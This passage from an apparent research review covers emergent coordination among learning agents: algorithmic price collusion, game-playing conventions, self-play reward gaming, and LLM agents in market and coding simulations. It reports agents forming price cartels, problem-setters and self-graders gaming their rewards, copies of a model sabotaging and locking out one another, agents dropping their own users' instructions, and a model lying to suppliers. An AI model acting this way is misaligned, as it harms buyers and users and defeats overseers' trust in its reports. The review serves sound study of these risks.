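Calvano and colleagues partly answer this by calculating the best possible strategy against each program's final one. In about half the runs of the main experiment, both programs were already responding as well as possible at the prices they had reached, and the profit they missed was only 0.2% on average. If a seller cannot gain by undercutting when prices are well above the competitive level, it must be because the rival would react. The evidence for real punishment is therefore strong in those runs and weaker in the other half.

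The programs may not have been punishing cheating in particular. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin, whose work Pai and colleagues describe, found that Q-learning programs in the same market also punish a rival that raises its price. This is consistent with the one run that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, where prices starting from any pair other than the usual one first fell and then climbed back. The programs seem to have learned to return to familiar prices this way after any disturbance, and this response still deters undercutting.

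### More sellers, unequal costs and changing demand

Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, mildly | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
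| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though later results are more mixed. Part of the decline in the simulations occurs because learning is harder with more sellers, and four sellers need tables with more than 750,000 entries. The gain with three sellers rose to about 75% when the programs had more time to explore.

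When the sellers had unequal costs, the pricing programs settled on prices that favoured the less efficient seller. This lowered total profit, but the cost difference did not seem to make coordination harder. Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, because the firms must also agree on how to divide the profit.

Entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Fewer than 10% of those runs ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable. Firms enter and leave real markets, so this result limits how far the 85% figure can be generalised. The researchers tested each complication separately, and several at once might weaken collusion further.

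Real pricing programs are unlikely to update at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two sellers of identical products change their prices alternately. Each program saw only its rival's current price and could choose from seven prices, so its table had just 49 entries, one for each pair of prices. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down and then jumped back up in a single step. The seller that made the first cut lost money overall.

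With 25 prices to choose from, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. The sellers gradually undercut each other until one of them jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. The same seller always made the costly jump, while the other benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so buyers would pay too much in this market, even though the price chart would look like lively competition most of the time.

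Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, gave the programs a forecast of demand, which firms increasingly have. Demand was high or low with equal probability in each period, and both programs received this information before setting their prices. The immediate gain from undercutting is largest when demand is high, because there are more customers to win.

When δ was 0.96, the most common outcome, in 49% of runs, was a single price that both sellers charged whatever the demand. It earned them 81% of monopoly profit on average. The smallest possible price cut lost money on average, but it was profitable in 17% of tests when demand was low and 31% when demand was high. That is much more often than in Calvano and colleagues' test, at least partly because the products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market.

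At medium values of δ, roughly 0.70 to 0.85, the programs most often charged less when demand was high than when it was low. The economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner had predicted this in 1986. They reasoned that if sellers cannot resist undercutting each other in good times, they can sustain collusion only by lowering the price then, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. Ye points out that this pattern makes collusion harder to identify. An investigator might well take falling prices in a boom as a sign of competition. The pattern depended on both programs seeing demand. If only one did, the other responded to its low prices in good times as it would to cheating, and prices fell everywhere.

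### Deep reinforcement learning

Tables become impractical when a program has to consider many prices, products and conditions. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested two common methods. Deep Q-networks use a neural network to estimate the Q-values, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing rule directly. The markets had three or five sellers, and buyer behaviour ranged from always choosing the cheapest product to merely being more likely to choose a cheaper one.

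In all 90 runs, prices ended above the competitive level of 1.01, and on average they were above the monopoly price of 1.50. The sellers' prices moved in cycles. With three sellers and buyers who always chose the cheapest product, two sellers might charge 2.00 and sell nothing while the third charged about 1.50 and served the whole market. The simulation divided buyers among sellers in an artificial way, which allowed profits to sometimes exceed a monopolist's.

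In a third of the runs, the researchers hid the rivals' prices, expecting this to make coordination harder, but the results were much the same. The researchers suggest that each program could infer enough about its rivals from its own profits. But each program set its price using only its own last price and its cost, so it could not respond directly to a rival's price cut. The high prices in those runs therefore probably did not depend on the kind of punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. The main paper reports no tests in which a program was forced to cut its price, so the cause of the high prices in the other runs is also unclear.

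One possible remedy is to ban pricing programs from taking rivals' prices into account. Klein notes that this would prevent collusion in his market, but warns that it might fail elsewhere. The runs with hidden prices support his warning, as does the earlier finding that programs that ignore each other can drift towards higher prices when their experiments coincide.

### Whether firms would ever see the profits

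The most damaging criticism is that the programs take too long to learn to collude. Convergence took at least 400,000 periods, which Calvano and colleagues acknowledge would mean several years even if a period lasted only a few minutes. Den Boer and colleagues compared this with the discounted profit the programs were supposed to maximise. When the discount factor δ is 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total, so collusive profits that arrive hundreds of thousands of periods later have almost no effect on it.

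During those 165 periods, the programs choose almost every price at random, so their profits depend on which prices are on the list. Most of Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices were above the competitive level. On the scale of the two-price table, two sellers that pick from this list at random earn 28 each per period, compared with 22 under competition. With a list centred on the competitive price, they would earn only 17. Den Boer and colleagues add that nobody could draw up the original list without knowing the competitive and monopoly prices, although the programs supposedly start with no knowledge of the market. Calvano and colleagues also tried a list that extended down to just below cost, and the final profit gain remained above 60%, which answers the concern about where prices end up but not the one about early profits.

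A discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would suit a firm that changes its prices about once a year, so it is a strange choice for one that reprices every few minutes. A firm that updates daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7% would have a δ of about 0.9999, and could care about profits tens of thousands of periods ahead. However, Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1. In the two-price market, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium with punishments fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

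Faster learning is also an imperfect fix, because it can prevent these strategies from forming. While a rival still prices mostly at random, its prices hardly depend on what anyone did before, so an algorithm has no punishment to learn about. In the two-price market, a strategy that punishes a price cut and then forgives it becomes an equilibrium only once the share of random choices drops below 29%, which took about 12,300 periods in den Boer and colleagues' main simulation. Reducing random choices ten times faster shortened the wait to about 1,230 periods, but the share of runs that ended in an equilibrium with punishments fell from 46% to 16%, and to 1% at a hundred times the original speed.

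Their other main objection is that nobody has explained why both firms would choose this algorithm. They set Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known method that chooses a price more often the more that price has earned, and does not track what the rival charged. The table shows discounted profit for the firm on the left when δ is 0.9999, on a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit.

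| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 37 | 62 |
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 26 | 49 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which choosing Exp3 is equivalent to charging the low price. But the comparison puts Q-learning at a disadvantage, because it covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end of them the Q-learning program was still choosing about 70% of its prices at random. The table therefore shows that a firm shouldn't use an untrained Q-learning program to set its customers' prices, but it provides little evidence about a program that has finished learning.

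The version of *Artificial Collusion* in the journal *Management Science* makes the point about choice more strongly. The simulated competitors are committed to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and they start at the same moment. The paper argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that competition agencies do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out an agreement or write them with collusion in mind.

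den Boer and colleagues also dislike the word "autonomous". Someone who studied the equations could have known beforehand that strategies with punishments were among the possible outcomes, because the programmer let prices depend on past prices and made experimentation fade. A well-meaning programmer might do this without realising the consequences. So might a dishonest one on purpose, and the code would look the same. The outcome can therefore be unintended and still foreseeable.

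### Training in advance, shared software and faster learners

If a firm trained its program in a simulator, the slow and costly learning would be over before the program set prices for real customers. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by pairing trained programs with new partners that had been trained elsewhere, with random experimentation switched off. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with their old partners. The profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

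That is still far longer than 165 periods, and the new partners met in exactly the market they had trained for. A real firm doesn't know its customers' demand in advance and can learn it only by selling to them. Den Boer and colleagues cite a study by Nicolas Eschenbaum and co-authors, in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. Training in advance shortens the process, but there is only weak evidence that it would produce collusion in a real market.

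Rivals may use the same algorithm because they rent it from the same supplier. Schlechtinger and colleagues assume that online sellers would tend to use similar products, so they mostly study similar programs together. Klein describes a theoretical model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a supplier designs its program knowing that the program may face a copy of itself, and prices rise even if only one firm adopts it. But the supplier's design choice raises prices in that model, so it doesn't show that learning programs from one supplier would learn to charge high prices on their own if the shops started using them at different times.

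The simulations have only partly tested how similar the programs need to be. Klein got similar results when the two programs had different learning rates. Den Boer and colleagues expect moderate differences in settings to matter little, but are less sure about different starting times. A program that starts later would have to learn against a rival that had already stopped experimenting, which is a different learning problem from the one in these studies.

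Schlechtinger and colleagues cite work by Matthias Hettich in which deep Q-networks learned high prices sooner than table-based programs did. But their own runs lasted 3.65 million steps each, so they don't show that a firm would benefit soon enough to matter. Better learning can also lead to lower prices. According to den Boer and colleagues, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices became competitive when programs also took account of what their other prices would have earned. Such programs may find out sooner that undercutting pays. The result fits the remedy that Banchio and Mantegazza derived for spontaneous coupling.

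Even so, den Boer and colleagues think algorithmic collusion is possible. They believe a capable colluding program would need one part that looks for a shared high price, another that competes well, and a third that works out which of the two suits the current rival. Two of these researchers have helped build algorithms of roughly this kind. Those programs show that collusion is feasible, but because they were designed to collude, they don't show that it would arise by accident.

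In a December 2025 review, Pai and colleagues describe the existence, convergence and identification of collusion among learning programs as "far from settled". In the studies they cover, some programs reach competitive prices, some cycle between prices, and others keep prices high for long periods. Neural networks make the results harder to interpret, because high prices may mean only that training stopped too early or used too little data. Making each seller cut its price in turn, and checking whether either could have earned more, would help to distinguish collusion from inadequate training.

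## Strategies and conventions that arise when agents are trained together in games

Agents trained together in games where they can move, use tools or send signals develop more varied joint behaviour than pricing programs, which can produce only patterns of prices. Some of these behaviours are strategies, such as knocking a rival out of the way. Others are conventions, which are arbitrary habits or signals that work only because everyone follows them, like driving on the left.

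### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other agent from the game for a while, but the shooter earns no points for this. Each agent was a deep Q-network that learned only from its own score and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings.

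The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or the time-out was long, and less often when apples were plentiful and the time-out was short. An agent that removes its rival has the apples to itself for a time, so agents rewarded only for collecting apples learned to fight.

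In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey. Every wolf close to the capture earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues think the larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A table of payoffs like the one for the two shops would not show this difference, since both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma.

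### Hide-and-seek

In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so it can keep facing new problems even when its reward is simple. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

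| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
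| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. But a quirk in the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker could ride a box by standing on it and gripping it. Some hiders found another loophole and fled the play area, carrying boxes as shields.

The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching a box each. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in.

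The scores were a poor guide to these behaviours. When both sides improve equally, their scores can stay the same. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock every box. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They warn that such measures will become difficult and costly to design as simulated worlds grow.

### Conventions that outsiders do not share

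Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In those games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, however, an unexpected move by a partner can ruin the agent's plan.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how self-play leads to this problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, nine of the levers give 1 point and the other gives 0.9. In self-play, the agent controls both players, so it can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. Separate training runs will probably settle on different levers, so agents from two runs match only one time in nine on average and score about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the remaining lever, which is the only one that stands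 out, but agents trained in self-play learn to avoid it because 0.9 is less than 1.

Agents can also drift away from a language they have already learned. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each agent valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with each other to earn better deals. When the researchers updated both agents during this practice, their language diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so it gave the agents no reason to keep to English. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that if messages are limited or penalised, joint training rewards agents for conveying only the distinctions their partners need. It cites work by Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe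 Kiela that found similar drift.

Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by keeping one partner fixed and returning to the human dialogues for one update after every four rounds of practice. The trained agent then beat its fixed partner 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. It reached agreement with people in 67% of negotiations, compared with 77% for an agent that had only imitated people. The agent still used English, but some of its skill seems to have been specific to the partner it had practised with.

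Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, looked for the same weakness in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They trained some agents by self-play, some within a population of agents, and some with a model that imitated human players. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people, built the human model from some of them and used the rest to build a separate simulated partner for testing. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Overall, the agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than both other types. They did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other types in the remaining two.

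The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction at each stage of the task, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. The gap was smaller with real people than with the simulated partner, probably because people learned to work around the agents. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that training in a wide enough range of situations might remove much of the problem without any human data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) similarly varies both the partners and the kitchens. Its method did better than earlier ones with unfamiliar agents and simulated people, and the researchers also tested it with 73 human players.

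The largest drop in scores was in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers, and can score up to 25 points together. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with one leading method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from different training runs play together. In one cross-play pairing, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

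Conventions can arise without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi, using an algorithm known from poker research. The runs produced different conventions, and players whose conventions differed misunderstood each other.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which shuffles the colour names separately for each player during training so that no colour can acquire a private meaning. Cross-play scores rose to 15.32, and agents scored as well as before with the partners they had trained with. The cross-play average reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. But other-play only removes conventions that depend on the shuffled labels, and one agent still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

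Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent came from a group that averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed only in their random starting points. Agents that play well with others trained the same way may therefore still play poorly with people.

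Avoiding conventions can lower the best possible score. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 in cross-play, while agents trained by a method that avoids conventions scored 20.52 and 20.41. A developer who tested only with the original partners would choose other-play. Another solution is to give every agent the same conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents all receive the same written conventions and write Hanabi-playing programs for partners they have never met. They are also warned that the program with the highest self-play score may not be the best choice.

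### Language models that train each other

Researchers now use related methods to train language models, often with one model writing problems and another solving them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started both from the same model and had the solver try to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the problem-setter wrote an easier, related one for practice. The solver attempted each practice problem eight times, and if it succeeded in a share s of those attempts, the problem-setter received a reward of 1 − s. The reward was zero if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. The problem-setter was therefore rewarded most for a problem that the solver proved in only one of its eight attempts.

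With this reward alone, the problem-setter learned to write long, convoluted statements with clauses joined by "or". Such statements eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, but less than 10% of the original statements. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on but proved fewer of the statements that mattered. The researchers noticed the flaws by reading problems during a long test run, and confirmed the pattern by counting the "or" statements and measuring their length. The convoluted problems became common only after about four million attempted proofs, so a shorter experiment could have missed them.

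To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues had a third copy of the model score each problem for clarity and relevance, and multiplied the problem-setter's reward by that score. They kept this copy's weights fixed during self-play. The problems stayed normal, and the estimated share of statements the solver would eventually prove rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. That gain is small, as the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The damage was much greater when the problem-setter also could not see the unproved statements, since self-play then did no better than training the solver alone. Stopping the problem-setter from learning also prevented convoluted problems, but the solver soon ran out of useful practice and did worse than it had with them.

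The two models can also fail because of how the solver learns. With one common training method, the solver became so predictable that it solved most problems either every time or never. The problem-setter received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes formal verification as a training signal that models cannot exploit. It protects well against false proofs, but the paper's experiment in Lean shows its limit, because a proof checker does not assess whether a problem was worth solving. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the question-setter gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so training breaks down if faulty questions get through. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and filters on each of two tasks. Removing the filter on proposed problems caused an irreversible collapse whatever the rewards were. The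 collapse came faster when the problem-setter's reward used the true answers but the solver's did not.

A similar problem arises when one model both writes answers and grades them. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write computer programs and to score pairs of its own programs between 0 and 1. The grader's reward was higher the closer its scores were to the results of tests run on the programs. They warn that in a naive version, the two roles "collude". If the grader is trained on pairs of wrong programs, the model can learn to write empty ones, which are easy to mark as wrong. They prevented this by including at least one correct program in every pair. They also describe a simpler failure, in which the grader gives every program 0.5 to avoid being badly wrong. To prevent that, they rewarded the grader only for scores within 0.2 of the correct one. With both rules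 in place, the model wrote better programs than one trained only to write them.

In that experiment, the writer's reward still came from real tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a model whose reward comes from its own grades. The model can raise its reward by improving its answers or by marking them more generously, and training does not distinguish between the two. Over 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, a separate test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points and ended well below where it had started. The reward could not have revealed this decline, because generous marking raises it. Using a second model as the grader may not prevent the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and a grader from the same family can drift together until the grades are meaningless.

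When a team of agents shares a reward, one agent can contribute almost nothing and receive the same credit as the rest. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found such "lazy agents" among language models and traced them to how a common training method calculates its updates. Its remedy is to estimate how much each agent influenced the result. Extra rewards for teamwork can also cause problems. The survey describes coordinating agents that earned a bonus for parallel work by starting helpers that did nothing useful.

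*Avalon-M1* (2026) nevertheless trains every agent on the team's result, with no individual credit, and lets the agents work out their own roles and hierarchy. It cites the hide-and-seek teams as a precedent. The developers want the agents to divide the labour but deliberately don't specify how, so they have to watch the team work to find out which agent does what.

### From games to systems in use

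The agents in Gathering, hide-and-seek and Hanabi had no human examples to copy, so their aggression, shelters and private signals must have come from the rewards, the rules and repeated play. We can be less sure of this with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how people cheat, conspire and use codes. The older games are therefore clearer evidence that optimisation alone can produce joint behaviour nobody intended.

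Experiments in games cannot show how often unintended joint behaviour arises in real use, because the results depend heavily on the settings. Hide-and-seek went through six stages in its standard form, but only two when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each side. The studies of language models don't provide a rate either. Researchers usually describe a degenerate solution to introduce a method that prevents it, so their reports are little help in estimating how many joint training runs go wrong.

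## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In most experiments with language-model agents, the weights stay fixed, so any joint behaviour must come from the agents' earlier training, their instructions and the text they read as they work. The agents also need no long learning period, because earlier training has already taught them a good deal about prices, teamwork and cheating. When two agents do the same thing, they may have responded to each other, or they may be copies of one model giving the same answer to the same question. Researchers can often tell which happened by changing one line of the text the agents read and rerunning the experiment.

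### Agreeing on prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning programs. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent received its unit cost, a warning not to price above a ceiling, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It also received past prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods. Its input did not include the demand formula or the fact that its rival was a program, and the two agents could affect each other only through their prices.

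The researchers compared two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The profit-focused version added that the agent should do nothing that undermined profitability. The exploratory version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Neither version mentioned keeping prices up or punishing a rival.

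The experiment used GPT-4, a model from 2023, with 21 runs for each version of the instructions. Average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both versions, but clearly higher under the profit-focused one, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given this version consistently answered yes when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so they weren't missing any information. The difference seems to come from what the instructions emphasised.

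The language models reached high prices within 300 periods, while Q-learning took hundreds of thousands. The objection that collusion takes too long to learn is therefore much weaker for language models.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. In both cases the researchers also erased the agent's other notes. This alone could have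 changed prices, but it would not explain why the two sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

The notes affect prices, but only slightly, and fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation. The evidence of punishment is also weak. Under the profit-focused instructions, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. Under the exploratory instructions, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the response seems too small to make undercutting unprofitable on its own. Forcing one agent to cut its price would be a more direct test.

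In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with random noise, unequal demand, firms that use different pricing agents, and the much newer GPT-5.2. They also found similar behaviour in auctions. *Institutional AI* describes 2024 work in which firms run by language models sold several products and chose how much of each to make. The firms divided the markets between them without exchanging messages.

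A merchant could cause collusion while acting in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a pricing game in which each bought at the same wholesale price and maximised its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

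Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion. The messages leave little doubt that the agents with a private channel colluded. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has seen price-fixing in a longer and messier setting. In its Vending-Bench test, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. The instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, but they do not suggest forming a cartel.

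Several of Anthropic's Claude models have formed cartels in business simulations. The business magazine Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one among rivals run by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. In one case it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke such agreements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a game in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to start collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

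These agreements did not always hold. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. Each drink cost the sellers $1.50. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that by September this pattern had changed. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and neither of its two rivals colluded. Opus 5.5 was still dishonest in other ways, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds to customers.

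The models may have behaved this way partly because they thought the test was a game. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation. Before joining one cartel, it reasoned that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that no rule forbade coordinating prices. When it declined to collude, it seemed worried about a penalty. The Arena is therefore poor evidence of how often such a model would fix prices for a real shop. But the instructions cannot fully explain the collusion, since Opus 5.5 was also told to make money and never colluded.

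Anthropic explains the collusion in its own pricing game by saying that competition can disappear when agents all act alike. That explanation fits copies of one model better than it fits the Arena, where models from different companies joined the same cartel. The agents in the Arena could talk to each other, and each stood to gain from an agreement.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic gives examples of how alike such copies can be. In one experiment, 30 agents came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. Agents with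 similar projects ran into the same failures, even though they could have talked to each other.

Agents' tendency to make the same choice, harmless when it duplicates a title, can overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Frequent requests would have been a reasonable tactic for a single agent that needed a slot quickly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents likewise settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered everyone's score.

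Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers. These examples were also striking enough to report, and Anthropic does not say how often similar groups behaved sensibly.

Identical agents can divide up work without being told to. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within the assigned code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only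 12 of the same flaws.

Groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game settled on their own ways of sharing the work. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes because they rarely edited one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were poor in every case.

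Groups also failed to pool what they knew. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one were split among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using other models 17–36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Trusting a lone dissenter more would help here but could hurt in other settings. When one of four sources lied to an agent choosing routes, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

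The most hostile behaviour came from three copies of one model with incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was never resolved.

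With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Even with the newer models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent in some runs locked out the others before reversing this and making peace.

Anthropic designed the conflict, though it was inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Nobody told the agents to use sabotage, and in many of the runs that ended peacefully, they asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes that ended in a truce, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version of the program, and those whose versions lost dropped their own users' instructions. This was more orderly than fighting, but the agents decided by themselves which users' wishes to follow.

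### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents that write code. It reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts some agents once for each round they played. Every agent received a programming problem with automatic tests, and in nearly all cases one test could be passed only with a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

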